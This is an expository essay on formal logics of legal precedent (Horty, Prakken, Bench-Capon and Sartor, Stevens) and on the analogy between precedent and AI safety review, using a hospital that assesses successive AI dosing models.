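The court still has to keep its rulings consistent. Suppose a court had held in another case that a stay of 8 months or less, with 60 per cent of income earned abroad, leaves domicile unchanged. A third taxpayer was away for 15 months and also earned 60 per cent abroad, so the court must find a change under the first ruling. If it adds that 7 months would have been enough, the rulings together imply that a person who is away for 8 months and earns 60 per cent abroad both has and hasn't changed domicile. The court can avoid this by naming any figure from 9 to 15 months. Until some court names a figure below 12, courts can still decide either way on stays of 9 to 11 months with 60 per cent of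 income earned abroad.

### Why Horty's first version with dimensions collapsed

Horty's first attempt to extend the reason model to dimensions, published in 2019, gave a different answer in the tax example. Under that version, the court could still decide against the taxpayer who was away for 24 months, even after a ruling that 12 months is enough. Prakken finds this counterintuitive and reports that Horty had noticed the problem.

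The problem came from how the model turned values into reasons. "At least 12 months abroad" is a reason for change, and "at most 24 months abroad" is a reason against it. The first taxpayer was away for 30 months, so "at most 24 months" wasn't true of her, and the first court can't have held that anything outweighed it. The next court can therefore treat it as a new reason and distinguish the precedent. It can do the same on any dimension where the new case is even slightly weaker, so the precedent binds only cases that are at least as strong on every dimension. This is the same constraint as in the result model. The court's statement about 12 months has no effect, so the model loses the distinction between the ratio and remarks made in passing.

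There are several repairs, each with a drawback. Horty's revised model of 2020 avoids the collapse but depends on the reference values described earlier, which are often hard to find in the decisions.

Rigoni's model relies on switching points. Suppose a taxpayer was abroad for 30 months, earned 75 per cent of her income there and kept her house in her home country. The court found a change of domicile, giving as its reason that she was away for at least 24 months. A second taxpayer was abroad for 27 months, earned 50 per cent of her income there and also kept her house. Prakken's illustrative cut-offs treat any share from 31 to 59 per cent as neutral, so her lower share gives the court no new reason against change. The first court had already held that a stay of at least 24 months outweighs keeping the house, so the precedent binds. If she had earned only 25 per cent abroad, that would count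 against change and the court would be free to decide either way.

These distinctions seem sensible, but the cut-offs are hard to set in advance and can conflict with what courts later say. The same illustration treats stays of 7 to 17 months as neutral, so a court that rules 12 months sufficient would be relying on a value that supposedly favours neither side.

Under Prakken's own alternative, which keeps only the ordering of the values, a dimension left out of the ruling can no longer make a difference. To avoid this drawback, he considers letting a court distinguish whenever the new case is weaker on a dimension outside the ruling. This has the same effect as a ruling that covers every dimension and keeps the actual value wherever the court named no other. He also considers letting any value outside the ruling count as an exception, but then a court could use even a better value to escape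 the precedent. He leaves open a mixed model in which people can mark which side a value favours but don't have to.

For safety review, a ruling that covers every dimension seems the best of these. Suppose a model scores 94 per cent on the dosing tests, and the hospital's reviewer accepts it and records that 90 would have been enough. A later model that scores 92 meets that part of the ruling. On everything the reviewer didn't relax, such as how many answers a pharmacist reads, the later model must be at least as good as the accepted one. If the ruling left those dimensions out, nobody would have to check them, even though a feature that no reviewer mentioned can still matter to safety.

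### Does a rule bind if later courts can narrow it?

Lawyers often describe a ratio as a rule, and some legal theorists think the reason model gives such rules too little force. *The logic of precedent* (Horty, 2025) introduces the dispute with an example about a family. Jack and Jo have agreed to treat each other's decisions about their children as precedents. Emma, who is nine, has done her chores and her homework but hasn't finished her dinner. Jo lets her stay up to watch television because she is nine. The next evening Max, who is twelve, asks Jack if he can do the same. He has done his chores but hasn't finished his dinner or his homework. Jack refuses because Max hasn't finished his homework.

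Max can complain that he is over nine and that Jo laid down a rule that children of nine or over can stay up. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin would agree with him, because they think a precedent lays down a rule that controls every later case it covers, unless a court with the necessary authority overrules it. On the more common view, Jack can narrow the rule to "children of nine or over can stay up unless they haven't done their homework". The objection is that if Jack can rewrite the rule whenever he dislikes its result, the rule doesn't constrain him at all.

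The usual reply, which goes back to A. W. B. Simpson and Joseph Raz, relies on the two limits on distinguishing described earlier: the new rule may only add conditions to the old one, and it must still support the old result. Jack therefore can't restrict television to girls, because that would admit a seven-year-old girl whom Jo's rule excluded. Nor can he restrict it to children who have finished their dinner, because Emma hadn't. But the two limits are weak by themselves, because Jack could satisfy both by adding a condition that excludes children called Max.

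Horty answers by looking at the weighing behind the rule. Jo held that being nine outweighs an unfinished dinner. Jack has to accept this, so he would have to let Max stay up if the dinner were the only factor against it. The homework is a new factor against it, which Jo never weighed. Max's name isn't a factor, so it can't justify an exception. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty proves that two apparently different accounts of precedent are equivalent. In the first, courts modify earlier rules within the permitted limits, and in the second, they decide cases so that the ranking of reasons stays consistent. He prefers to describe courts as building up a shared ranking of reasons, one decision at a time.

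The legal philosopher Grant Lamond, who also sees a precedent as a court's weighing of reasons, denies that precedents lay down rules. He argues that if courts rewrote a rule every time they distinguished a case, no rule would last long enough to become established.

American free-speech law supports him on this. In *Police Department v. Mosley* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that the government can't restrict expression because of its content. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it made an exception for child pornography. Lawyers who need the exception cite *Ferber*, rather than citing *Mosley* as if it had always contained the exception. Horty's model can represent this by treating the rule from each case as a default, which holds unless a higher-ranked rule also applies. The later rule takes priority where both apply, and the earlier one remains in force everywhere else.

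These replies show that courts can be constrained even when they are free to distinguish, but not that the constraint is as strong as Alexander and Sherwin want. In the trade secrets example, 32 of the 64 situations involve deception. If $c_1$ had laid down a strict rule that deceived plaintiffs win, it would settle all 32. In the reason model it settles only 16, because a later court is free to distinguish it whenever the product can also be reverse-engineered. Later decisions can close this gap. If a court found for a deceived plaintiff despite all three of the defendant's factors, and again gave only the deception as its reason, that decision would settle all 32 in the reason model too.

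Strict rules make it easier to predict what a court will do, but they produce bad results in cases that nobody foresaw. In safety review, those bad results seem to outweigh the gain in predictability. Suppose a reviewer wrote that a model is acceptable because it passed the dosing tests. As a strict rule, this would oblige the next reviewer to accept any model that passes the tests, including one that places orders by itself. Under the reason model, the next reviewer could decide differently because of the link to the pharmacy. But this works only if someone has listed "places orders" as a factor against acceptance, just as the answer to Jack depends on a list that leaves out children's names.

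Horty also argues in his book that people outside the law reason this way too, and that it is a sensible way for people with different values to reach common priorities. This would suit a group of reviewers who disagree about how much each safeguard matters. They wouldn't have to settle every comparison in advance, but each would have to respect the comparisons the others had already made.

### Conflicting precedents and higher courts

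So far the case base has been consistent, and real ones often aren't. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives a small example:

| | Plaintiff's factors | Defendant's factors | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | security measures | reverse-engineerable, disclosed | plaintiff |
| Case 2 | security measures, deceived | reverse-engineerable | defendant |
| Case 3 | security measures, deceived | reverse-engineerable, disclosed | undecided |

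The plaintiff in Case 2 had a stronger case than the plaintiff in Case 1 but lost. Under the result model, Case 1 requires a decision for the plaintiff in Case 3, while Case 2 requires a decision for the defendant.

Horty's definition for the reason model works even less well when the case base is inconsistent. It depends on which decisions would keep the case base consistent, and no decision can do that once a conflict exists. Prakken points out that both outcomes then count as forced in every new case, even those unrelated to the conflict. Checking each precedent separately, with the two conditions given earlier, limits this problem to cases that both conflicting precedents cover.

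Courts resolve most conflicts by asking who decided each case and when. A higher court's decisions normally bind the courts below it, a rule lawyers call vertical *stare decisis*. Some courts must also follow their own decisions, or those of courts of equal rank, under horizontal *stare decisis*. Bench-Capon notes that American federal appeal courts follow this horizontal rule, while New York State's appeal courts don't. A court can also choose to follow a decision that doesn't bind it, and the decision then gains that court's authority.

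The modal logic paper, by Cecilia Di Florio, Huimin Dong and Antonino Rotolo, builds these practices into a formal model. The model records the court and date of each case, which courts outrank which, and which courts bind which. It takes as given which precedents are relevant to a new case, so users can supply the result model's test or some other one. A relevant earlier decision is *potentially binding* if it comes from a court whose decisions bind the present court. It can lose this force in two ways:

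- A later court *overrules* it by deciding a case to which it is relevant the other way. The later court must either rank higher or be the same court, if that court isn't bound by its own decisions.
- The decision was made *per incuriam*, Latin for "through lack of care". Here this means that the court went against a binding precedent without the authority to do so.

If precedents still conflict after these exceptions, the most recent decision of the highest court prevails. Rank comes before date, so an older Supreme Court decision prevails over a newer one from the Court of Appeal.

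The paper's main example uses a simplified version of the civil courts of England and Wales. The Supreme Court isn't bound by its own decisions, the Court of Appeal and the High Court are bound by theirs, and county courts bind nobody. The High Court has to decide a new case, and six earlier decisions are relevant to it, from oldest to newest:

| | Court | Winner | Effect on the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
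| 1 | Supreme Court | plaintiff | none, because decision 3 overruled it |
| 2 | a lower court that binds the High Court | plaintiff | binding, but decision 3 outranks it |
| 3 | Supreme Court | defendant | binding, and prevails |
| 4 | High Court | plaintiff | none, because it went against decision 3 |
| 5 | county court | defendant | none |
| 6 | county court | plaintiff | none |

Plaintiffs won four of the six cases, including the most recent one, yet the High Court must find for the defendant.

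The two exceptions can interact. If a court overruled a precedent while ignoring a binding decision, the overruling doesn't count and the old precedent binds again. A court that departed from a precedent did nothing wrong if another court had already validly overruled that precedent. Checking whether one decision still stands may therefore require tracing a chain of others. The chain always ends, because there are finitely many decided cases and each step follows the order in which courts decided them.

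A lower court can't disregard a higher court's decision on the ground that it was made *per incuriam*, or carelessly. In *Cassell v Broome*, the English Court of Appeal remained bound by a decision of the House of Lords, then the highest court, even if that decision had been made *per incuriam*. The Court of Appeal can disregard only its own careless decisions. The model also leaves both outcomes possible if the highest court decided two conflicting cases at about the same time.

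Di Florio and colleagues' model handles mistaken decisions better than an earlier model by Broughton. According to them, if any decision in Broughton's initial case base violates a higher court's precedent, Broughton's model can't force a decision in any new case. Their own model discards the faulty decision. The work is still theoretical. It provides a logic that people could use to check a classifier's legal predictions, but doesn't test this on real cases.

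Safety reviewers could adopt the bookkeeping fairly easily by recording the date of each acceptance in the file, the body that granted it, and any later withdrawal. A national regulator's refusal could then override a hospital's earlier acceptance, and an acceptance that ignored a standing refusal would carry no weight. The preference for recent decisions needs more care. In law, it allows for changes in society and in a court's outlook. A later safety decision deserves more weight if the reviewer had new evidence, such as a year of incident reports, which the date alone doesn't show.

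In the legal model, overruling a precedent doesn't cancel other decisions that relied on it, unless they are also relevant to the case in which it was overruled. So if the hospital withdrew its acceptance of the first model after a dosing error, the acceptance its successor inherited from it could stay on file. The reviewer would need to record which acceptances depend on which, and reopen the dependent ones when an acceptance is withdrawn.

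## Whether the models explain relevance or presuppose it

In every example so far, someone had listed the factors and decided which side each one favours before the comparison began. The result and reason models define a relevant difference exactly, but only in terms of that list. They are therefore open to the objection that they assume what they were meant to explain.

### The circularity objection

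The objection has four premises:

1. A precedent binds a later court unless the new case has a relevant difference from it.
2. A relevant difference is always a listed factor.
3. A feature gets onto the list, with a direction, only because somebody has judged that it matters and which side it helps.
4. Nothing in the models makes that judgement or checks it.

If all four are true, the models put people's judgements of relevance in order and draw consequences from them, but they don't explain what makes a feature relevant.

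The first two premises restate the models' definitions, and the models' builders largely accept the other two. *Reasoning by Precedent*, by the legal philosopher Katharina Stevens (2018), points out that Horty, Bench-Capon and Rigoni begin their theories only after someone has sorted the features of a case. *Reasoning with Legal Cases* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon 2019) agrees and says that the criticism also applies to the other approaches in AI and law. HYPO does work out its dimensions from the facts, but with fixed tests that leave the parties nothing to argue about.

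Calling the models circular is a little too strong, though. They replace a hard question about two whole cases with easier questions about single features. That would be circular only if we then defined a relevant feature as one that makes two cases relevantly different. But the models don't explain what makes a feature relevant, and an example shows how much this omission can matter.

Suppose a new trade secrets dispute has exactly the same factors as $c_1$, the precedent in which a deceived plaintiff won. The defendant, who works for a health charity, lied his way into the plaintiff's factory, learned that the product contains a poison, and told only the health authority. None of the six factors covers this, and neither do CATO's 26. So $D(c_1, f)$ is empty, and both models force a decision for the plaintiff that most lawyers would want to reconsider.

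We can repair this by adding a factor for the defendant, $\delta_4$, "exposed a danger to the public". Now $D(c_1, f) = \{\delta_4\}$ and the court is free to decide either way. But we added $\delta_4$ because we could already see that it mattered, and the definition of $D$ did not help us find it.

The same thing can happen at the hospital. The successor might match the accepted model on every item in the reviewer's list but also remember earlier conversations, and so use one patient's weight to calculate another patient's dose. If nobody has listed memory as a factor, the reviewer will find no relevant differences.

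### Keeping the list separate from the comparison

A defender of the models can accept that they don't justify the choice of factors and still think they are useful. The models show what someone who accepts certain factors is committed to, just as a mathematical proof shows what follows from axioms it doesn't justify. Separating the choice of factors from the comparison of cases also makes it harder to do either dishonestly.

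In Stevens's example of the cheating, a cruel parent rewards one child for cleaning her room and punishes the other for cleaning hers, then claims to be consistent because one of them has a missing tooth. If any difference can justify different treatment, no two decisions are ever inconsistent. But if the parent has to work from a list of relevant factors, "missing tooth" must go on it as a reason for either reward or punishment. It then counts in every other decision about the children, including past ones, with results few parents would accept.

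Comparing precedents can also expose mistakes in the list of factors. If two precedents have the same factors and opposite outcomes, either one decision was wrong or the list leaves something out. The welfare benefit precedents described earlier contradicted one another in a similar way, because distance did not always favor the same side. So the fourth premise is slightly too strong. The models do provide some check on the list, but only once there are enough cases for some to conflict.

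The defence's weak point is when the list of factors closes. If it closes before anyone looks at the new case, the court can't take account of the poison. If the parties can add factors during the dispute, a party who dislikes a precedent can always add one that defeats it. We therefore need a test for admitting new factors, and the models don't supply one. Admitting only features that some court has already treated as relevant would exclude the poison too.

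It is hard to say how often this matters. Atkinson and Bench-Capon think far fewer than 10 per cent of cases raise a really novel situation, and note that systems with hand-written rules typically handle over 90 per cent of cases. But as with IBP, people usually choose the factors after reading the judgment, so we can't infer from the success rate how often a new dispute would depend on something nobody had listed.

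### Relevance from the purposes of the law

Donald Berman and Carole Hafner proposed a test for relevance in 1993. They argued that the law exists to serve social ends, and that we should look to those ends when factors conflict. Bench-Capon and Sartor formalise this idea in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*. In their model, a factor favours a side because deciding for that side when the factor is present promotes some value, such as public health or the enjoyment of property. Each factor is therefore described together with both the side it favours and the value it promotes.

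Berman and Hafner's example uses three old cases in which a defendant interfered with a plaintiff's pursuit of wild animals. In *Pierson v Post*, the plaintiff was hunting a fox with hounds on open land when the defendant killed it and carried it off. In *Keeble v Hickeringill*, the plaintiff made his living by luring wild ducks to his own pond, and the defendant maliciously frightened them away with guns. In *Young v Hitchens*, both parties were commercial fishermen, and the plaintiff was closing his nets when the defendant sped into the gap and caught the fish.

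| Factor | Favours | Value promoted | *Pierson* | *Keeble* | *Young* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff had not caught the animal | defendant | less litigation | yes | yes | yes |
| Plaintiff was earning a living | plaintiff | productivity | | yes | yes |
| Plaintiff was on his own land | plaintiff | property | | yes | |
| Defendant was earning a living | defendant | productivity | | | yes |
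| **Winner** | | | defendant | plaintiff | defendant |

The link between the first factor and litigation is that a clear rule about possession gives disappointed hunters less to sue over.

In this model, each side builds a *theory*. It chooses precedents and factors, forms rules from the factors, and ranks the rules that conflict. As in the reason model, a precedent ranks the winner's reason above the loser's. Here it also ranks the values behind the winning rule above those behind the losing one. Suppose that nobody has decided *Young* yet. The argument could go like this:

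1. The defendant cites *Pierson* and proposes that a hunter who hasn't caught the animal has no claim. This explains *Pierson* but not *Keeble*.
2. The plaintiff adds *Keeble* and proposes that earning a living outweighs the failure to catch the animal. This implies $\{\text{productivity}\} > \{\text{less litigation}\}$. The theory explains both precedents, and under it the plaintiff wins *Young*.
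3. The defendant replies that the plaintiff in *Keeble* needed both his livelihood and his own land to win. The fisherman was at sea, so *Keeble* no longer helps him. But to win *Young*, the defendant must also claim that less litigation outranks productivity, and no precedent supports that.
4. The defendant tries again, leaving out the land and adding his own livelihood. Now both sides promote productivity, and only the defendant also promotes less litigation. He needs $\{\text{productivity}, \text{less litigation}\} > \{\text{productivity}\}$.

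No precedent supports this last ranking either, but it is much easier to accept because the preferred set contains everything in the other set and more. According to Bench-Capon and Sartor, Berman and Hafner's analysis suggests that the judges in *Young* used the fourth theory.

This partly answers the objection, because the theories disagree about which features are relevant. The plaintiff's land matters in the third theory but not in the fourth. Bench-Capon and Sartor imagine a case with the same facts as *Keeble*, except that the plaintiff was hunting on common land. If he won, there would be no reason to think the land had ever mattered, but if he lost, we would need the land to explain why. So a claim that a feature is relevant becomes a hypothesis that later decisions can support or count against.

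Bench-Capon and Sartor prefer theories that explain more precedents, don't contradict themselves, use fewer factors and make fewer unsupported claims about rankings. They admit that using fewer factors can leave a theory open to attack. If it omits a factor that was present in one of its precedents, an opponent can add the factor and undermine the ranking drawn from that precedent. A safety reviewer should probably keep the extra factor, since checking an irrelevant feature usually does less harm than missing a relevant one.

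Values also help with features that nobody has listed. Exposing the poison promotes public health, so it can count as a factor even if no court has considered anything like it, whereas the missing tooth promotes no value. Values can also explain why one factor may replace another. In another of Bench-Capon and Sartor's examples, a doctor was liable for failing to treat a patient with whom she had a contract. A second patient had no contract, but the doctor was treating him in a hospital. This patient can argue that hospital practice, like a contract, implies a promise of careful treatment, and that holding doctors to this promise protects trust in both cases.

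But the values still come from outside the model, along with the cases, the factors and the links between factors and values. Bench-Capon and Sartor reduce this dependence by showing how to build factors from dimensions. One dimension is a hunter's control over an animal, which ranges from no contact, through seeing it, flushing it out and wounding it, to capture. The factor we take from this range can decide whether the fox hunter in *Pierson* has a case. "Gave chase" counts in his favour, but if we take only "had not caught the animal", nothing does. Bench-Capon and Sartor also suggest using values to choose the dimensions but don't work out how.

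Moving the judgement from features to values helps, because a community has far fewer values than a case has features, and people can debate them openly. But broad values can make too many facts relevant. With some ingenuity, a lawyer can connect almost any fact to productivity. Counting the values on each side doesn't work either. A poacher who catches a saleable animal on someone else's land could claim to promote both productivity and less litigation, but most people would still put the landowner's property first. If the parties disagree about how to rank the values, and the community has no settled ranking, Bench-Capon and Sartor think the dispute has moved from law into politics and morality.

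### Relevance found by comparing cases

Stevens thinks that comparing two cases directly can reveal relevant features that were not on any list. Atkinson and Bench-Capon quote her as saying that in analogy "anything may serve as a relevant difference". Her main example is *Dillon v. Legg*, in which a mother saw a careless driver kill her child. The Supreme Court of California let the mother claim damages for emotional distress and said that courts should consider, among other things, how closely the plaintiff was related to the victim.

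Suppose that the witness had been the child's kindergarten teacher. We can't use the factor "closely related" until we know whether it applies to her. If we compare her with a mother, we may notice that both love the child because they have cared for it, but that a teacher looks after many children at once, for a limited time and less intimately. Atkinson and Bench-Capon then consider Juliet's nurse in Shakespeare's play, who brought Juliet up and seems closer to her than her own mother is. None of the three differences applies to the nurse. The comparison shows that the number of children and the length and intimacy of the care may all matter, although nobody needed to think about them when the plaintiff was the mother.

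In *California v. Carney*, police searched a motor home in a San Diego car park without a warrant. Officers can often search cars this way, partly because people expect less privacy in a car than at home. The majority compared the living area to a locked car boot and allowed the search, while a dissenting judge compared it to a house. The majority relied on where the motor home stood, since an observer would have taken it to be in use as a vehicle. This gave later courts a reason to consider location, because a motor home in a trailer park might well count as a dwelling. No motor home had come before the court until then, so the earlier cases gave nobody a reason to list location as a relevant factor.

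Stevens has a good account of how people discover relevant features. She also needs to explain why some resemblances count and others don't, because, as she says in her dissertation (Stevens 2016), people can always find some similarity or difference between two cases. In her account, the earlier court's opinion fixes some features as relevant, and the later judge must find a counterpart in the new case for every feature in the ratio. The judge then tests the analogy with four critical questions. Two of them are whether the cases are similar in a *legally relevant* way and whether there are any *legally relevant* differences, so the test presupposes relevance and doesn't explain what makes a feature relevant.

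Rigoni's *AA-RM Wrestling* (2021) compares Stevens's account with the reason model, which Rigoni helped to develop, and reaches much the same conclusion. A case has endlessly many features, so someone must narrow them to those that might be relevant before comparing cases, and Stevens's account doesn't explain how. Someone must also decide which side each feature favors, because Stevens accepts, like the designers of HYPO, that only differences that count against the earlier result can justify distinguishing the earlier case. Rigoni concludes that Stevens's relevant features are simply factors.

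Rigoni also questions how the comparison would pick out differences. It selects the description of the new case that best matches the precedent, and any difference makes the match worse. Selecting for the best match therefore gives no reason to include differences, and he can't find another step that would add them. This is a serious weakness for safety review, because reviewers most need to find the differences.

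Rigoni credits Stevens's account with an advantage that the reason model can't copy, which is that a judge can use the new case to choose between several reasonable readings of an old opinion. But with several readings allowed, ten precedents with four readings each give $4^{10}$, or more than a million, possible versions of the case base. What a precedent stands for can also change with the case in front of the judge. The reason model better explains how a body of doctrine forms from many decisions. Rigoni finds no clear winner, and when he wrote, nobody had tested either account on a large and varied set of decisions. He wonders whether some judges reason one way and some the other.

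Atkinson and Bench-Capon thought in 2019 that computers would probably never make such comparisons for new situations, because they would need a comprehensive database of common sense. Their example was CYC, a project that had collected nearly a million hand-written axioms after 13 years and still needed 80,000 more statements for the first year of one application. Language models have since weakened this argument, because they can compare a teacher with a mother without such a database. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's other argument still holds. The judges in *Carney* disagreed about whether to treat a motor home as a car or a house, and there was no correct answer for a database to contain until they voted.

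A reviewer could compare the two systems side by side to look for candidates for the list before closing it. But Stevens also says that analogies persuade people by making them see two things as more alike than before, and a developer who chooses the analogy can take advantage of this. It would be safer to have someone else make the comparison, with instructions to look for differences.

### What makes an analogy good

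In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar means very little until we say in what respect. At an airport check-in, a bystander may group bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight and a passenger by destination. Once we name the respect, the word "similar" adds nothing, because we could just say that two bags weigh the same. If Goodman is right, we can't explain relevance by appealing to similarity. His argument applies equally to courts and safety reviewers, but it doesn't tell them which respects to choose.

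In Scott Brewer's *Exemplary Reasoning* (1996), which is written for lawyers, a feature is relevant if it appears in a rule that passes two checks. The lawyer first uses an example to find a rule that would justify treating two cases alike. Before applying it, the lawyer checks whether it gives acceptable results in other cases and whether there is a good reason for having it. In *Carney*, the rule might be that police can search a vehicle without a warrant if it can be driven away and stands where people normally park cars. The reason for the rule would be that vehicles are mobile and people expect less privacy in them.

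Stevens objects that in Brewer's account the rule determines what is relevant, so the analogy contributes nothing of its own. She accepts that we can usually state a rule once we have compared two cases, but thinks this doesn't show that the comparison never happened. Stevens and Brewer can both be right, because people may find a relevant feature by comparison and justify it with a rule.

Mary Hesse and Paul Bartha wrote mainly about science. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), Hesse distinguished the similarities between two things from the causal relations within each of them. Suppose two metal rods share several properties and the first conducts electricity. The shared properties support predicting that the second does too only if they have something to do with why the first one conducts. A shared arrangement of electrons would make the prediction reasonable, but shared length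 and colour alone would not. Hesse also required that the two things not differ in any property essential to the causal relation.

Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) extends this to relations that aren't causal, such as the steps of a mathematical proof. He requires a clear connection in the known case between the shared features and the result we want to carry over (*prior association*). He also requires some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would prevent it (*potential for generalisation*).

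Brewer's account and the value-based theories suit legal questions better, while Hesse's and Bartha's accounts suit empirical ones. Whether a motor home deserves the privacy of a house is a question about what ought to count as a reason, and a court with the authority to answer can settle it for later courts. But whether the hospital's successor model will give wrong doses is a question of fact, and no reviewer's decision can change the answer.

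Suppose the developer argues that the successor will be accurate because it closely resembles the accepted model. Under Bartha's first requirement, the reviewer needs to know why the accepted model was accurate. Perhaps it looked up every dose in the hospital's drug list. Under the second, the reviewer needs to know whether the successor does this too. If the developer has retrained the successor to answer from memory, the main reason for expecting accurate doses is gone, even if the two models have the same interface and similar test scores.

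Value-based theories also contain empirical claims. Bench-Capon and Sartor assume that hunters would sue one another more often if courts rewarded mere pursuit, but they offer no measurements. If a court relies on that assumption, its ruling will bind lower courts even if the assumption is false. But if a reviewer wrongly assumes that a pharmacist will notice wrong doses, patients may be harmed regardless of what is written in the file. A reviewer who lists the pharmacist's check as a factor therefore needs evidence of how many wrong doses it stops. The hospital still has to decide how many missed doses to tolerate, which is closer to the kind of decision courts make.

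## From a binding decision to evidence of safety

A court that follows a mistaken binding precedent has still done what the law requires, but patients may be harmed if a reviewer accepts a system because of an earlier, mistaken acceptance. A reviewer therefore has to separate two meanings of "binding" before relying on any of the legal models.

### Two senses of "binds"

In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer could be liable to a consumer with whom it had no contract. *Authority and Authorities* (Schauer, 2008) uses the case to explain legal authority. Cardozo reached his conclusion because he thought it was fair, efficient or otherwise desirable. A judge in a lower New York court later had to reach the same conclusion, even if she thought it was a bad idea, because Cardozo's court had said so. Such authority is *content-independent*,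 meaning that it comes from the source of a decision and not from its merits. A parent who runs out of arguments and says "Because I said so!" relies on the same kind of authority.

Schauer distinguishes being persuaded of a conclusion from accepting it on authority. A climate scientist is persuaded by her own investigations that global warming is a problem, while Schauer believes it because he trusts the scientists. He grants that scientists also rely on one another's word, but argues that authority matters far more in law than in science.

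Schauer (2007) similarly separates precedent from analogy in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*. Unlike a judge bound by a precedent, someone who uses an analogy chooses one of several earlier cases because it helps them make the best decision now.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the two senses *practical authority* and *theoretical authority*. A precedent has practical authority if it partly makes the law what it is. It has theoretical authority if the circumstances of the decision, such as who made it and what evidence and time they had, give good reason to think it was correct. Some legal systems officially give precedents only theoretical authority.

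An acceptance can have practical authority over what a hospital does, since staff may not be allowed to use a model without one. But it has only theoretical authority over whether the model is safe. The hospital reviewer's acceptance is good evidence that the first dosing model was safe if she studied the test data carefully, but almost no evidence if she signed the form without reading the file, even though her signature has the same official effect.

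Legal precedent can also require courts to overlook differences that matter, and Schauer's *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* argues that this is largely its purpose. Justice Potter Stewart dissented in *Griswold v. Connecticut*, where the US Supreme Court protected the use of contraception, but in *Roe v. Wade* he treated *Griswold* as a precedent for protecting abortion, despite the plain differences between the two issues. Schauer thinks a court can have good reasons for this, such as stability and predictability. Horty's models are less demanding, because a court may depart from a precedent whenever the new case has an additional factor favoring the side that lost before. Safety reviewers have even less room to overlook differences. Treating a model that places orders as equivalent to one that only gives advice may make the decision predictable, but the orders can still harm patients.

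### Where authority still has a place

Some questions in safety review have no answer until someone decides them. As Feakins and colleagues explain, engineers can't always eliminate a hazard, so regulators, users and developers have to decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. A nuclear plant, for example, always carries some risk of a radiological spill. Similarly, if tests show that a dosing model will probably cause one serious error every 50 years, someone still has to decide whether the time it saves nurses justifies that risk.

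If the hospital's board decides that it is, a later reviewer should respect the decision even if she would have been stricter. The board's authority here is practical, because it sets the standard rather than merely estimating something.

Fairness to developers is another, limited reason to respect earlier decisions. According to the encyclopedia entry, equality doesn't require a court to repeat a mistake, but it does matter when the first court could properly have decided either way. For example, some legal systems let an innocent buyer of stolen goods keep them, while others return them to the original owner. Either rule is defensible, but once a court has chosen one, it should apply it to the next buyer too.

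Suppose the hospital decided to tolerate up to a 2.5 per cent chance of a serious incident per year, and accepted one developer's model with an estimated risk of 2 per cent. A second developer whose model also has a 2 per cent risk can fairly expect acceptance, unless the hospital tightens the limit for everyone. If an audit then finds that the first model's risk was really 6 per cent, the hospital should reopen that acceptance, and a developer whose model has a 6 per cent risk can't demand the same treatment.

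Predictability supports the same division. Developers can plan if they know the limit and the hospital keeps to it, but that does not entitle them to have the hospital repeat a faulty estimate.

### The argument for carrying an acceptance over

Once the hospital has set its limit, an earlier acceptance can settle the question for a new system only if it is evidence about the new system's risk. The legal models were not designed to show that it is, so the argument needs further premises. The premises and derivation below are original to this reference.

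Let $P$ be the precedent system and $N$ the new one, with actual risks $r(P)$ and $r(N)$. Let $F_P$ and $F_N$ be their listed features, and let $\tau$ be the highest risk the hospital will tolerate. The argument has six premises:

1. *Sound precedent.* The precedent system was in fact acceptable: $r(P) \leq \tau$.
2. *Accurate descriptions.* $F_P$ and $F_N$ describe the two systems as they really are.
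3. *Complete list.* Every feature that bears on risk is listed. In given circumstances, the listed features $F$ therefore determine the risk, written $\rho(F)$.
4. *Monotone risk.* Adding a safety-favouring feature, or removing a risk-favouring one, never raises $\rho$, whatever the other features are.
5. *Same circumstances.* The use, the threats and the limit $\tau$ have not changed.
6. *No relevant difference.* $N$ has every safety-favouring feature of $P$ and no risk-favouring feature that $P$ lacked.

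The conclusion takes two lines:

$$r(N) = \rho(F_N) \leq \rho(F_P) = r(P)$$

$$r(P) \leq \tau, \quad \text{so} \quad r(N) \leq \tau$$

If there is no relevant difference, we can turn $F_P$ into $F_N$ just by adding safety-favouring features and removing risk-favouring ones. Monotone risk guarantees that none of these steps raises the risk, which gives the inequality in the first line. The two equalities depend on accurate descriptions, a complete list and the same circumstances. The second line uses the sound precedent.

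A court that follows the result model needs to find only that the new case has no relevant differences from the precedent, because it has a duty to follow precedent. The reviewer needs all six premises but can use the result model to check only the last.

The first line can also hold without the second. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often argue that an AI system is "no worse than baseline", where the baseline is a human or automated process that nobody formally certified. If the comparison is sound, it shows that the risk has not gone up, but not that the risk was acceptable to begin with.

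### Was the precedent system really acceptable?

Courts usually have to treat a binding precedent as correctly decided. A safety reviewer can't assume that an earlier system was correctly approved, because any mistake made about that system carries over to every acceptance that relies on it.

Suppose the hospital wrongly accepts a system in one out of every ten full reviews. If it reviews ten systems separately, it should expect about one mistake. If it instead reviews one system and carries the acceptance over to the other nine, there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten acceptances rest on the same mistake, and no later review is likely to reveal it.

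The best remedy is to check the original approval against the system's record since then. If the precedent system has handled 10,000 orders without a serious error, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 3 in 10,000. This assumes that the orders are independent and that staff would have noticed an error. Rarer harms require a much longer record. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the hospital would need about three million orders without an error.

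According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Supreme Court may overrule a precedent when people's understanding of the underlying facts has changed, but it also considers whether overruling would hurt those who relied on the decision. A safety review should give more weight to new facts and less to reliance than the Court does. If a hospital has reorganised its pharmacy around a model, that doesn't make the model any safer, though it may be a reason to withdraw the model in stages.

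### Do the descriptions match the systems?

A developer who wants an acceptance to carry over usually writes the description of the new system, and even an honest description can go out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications run on another company's model, which that company may update without telling the application's owner. The hospital could then compare the successor with an accepted system that has changed since the reviewer examined it.

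Recording exact versions solves part of this problem. If the supplier won't keep a version unchanged, the reviewer should record that as a risk-favouring feature and repeat the tests regularly.

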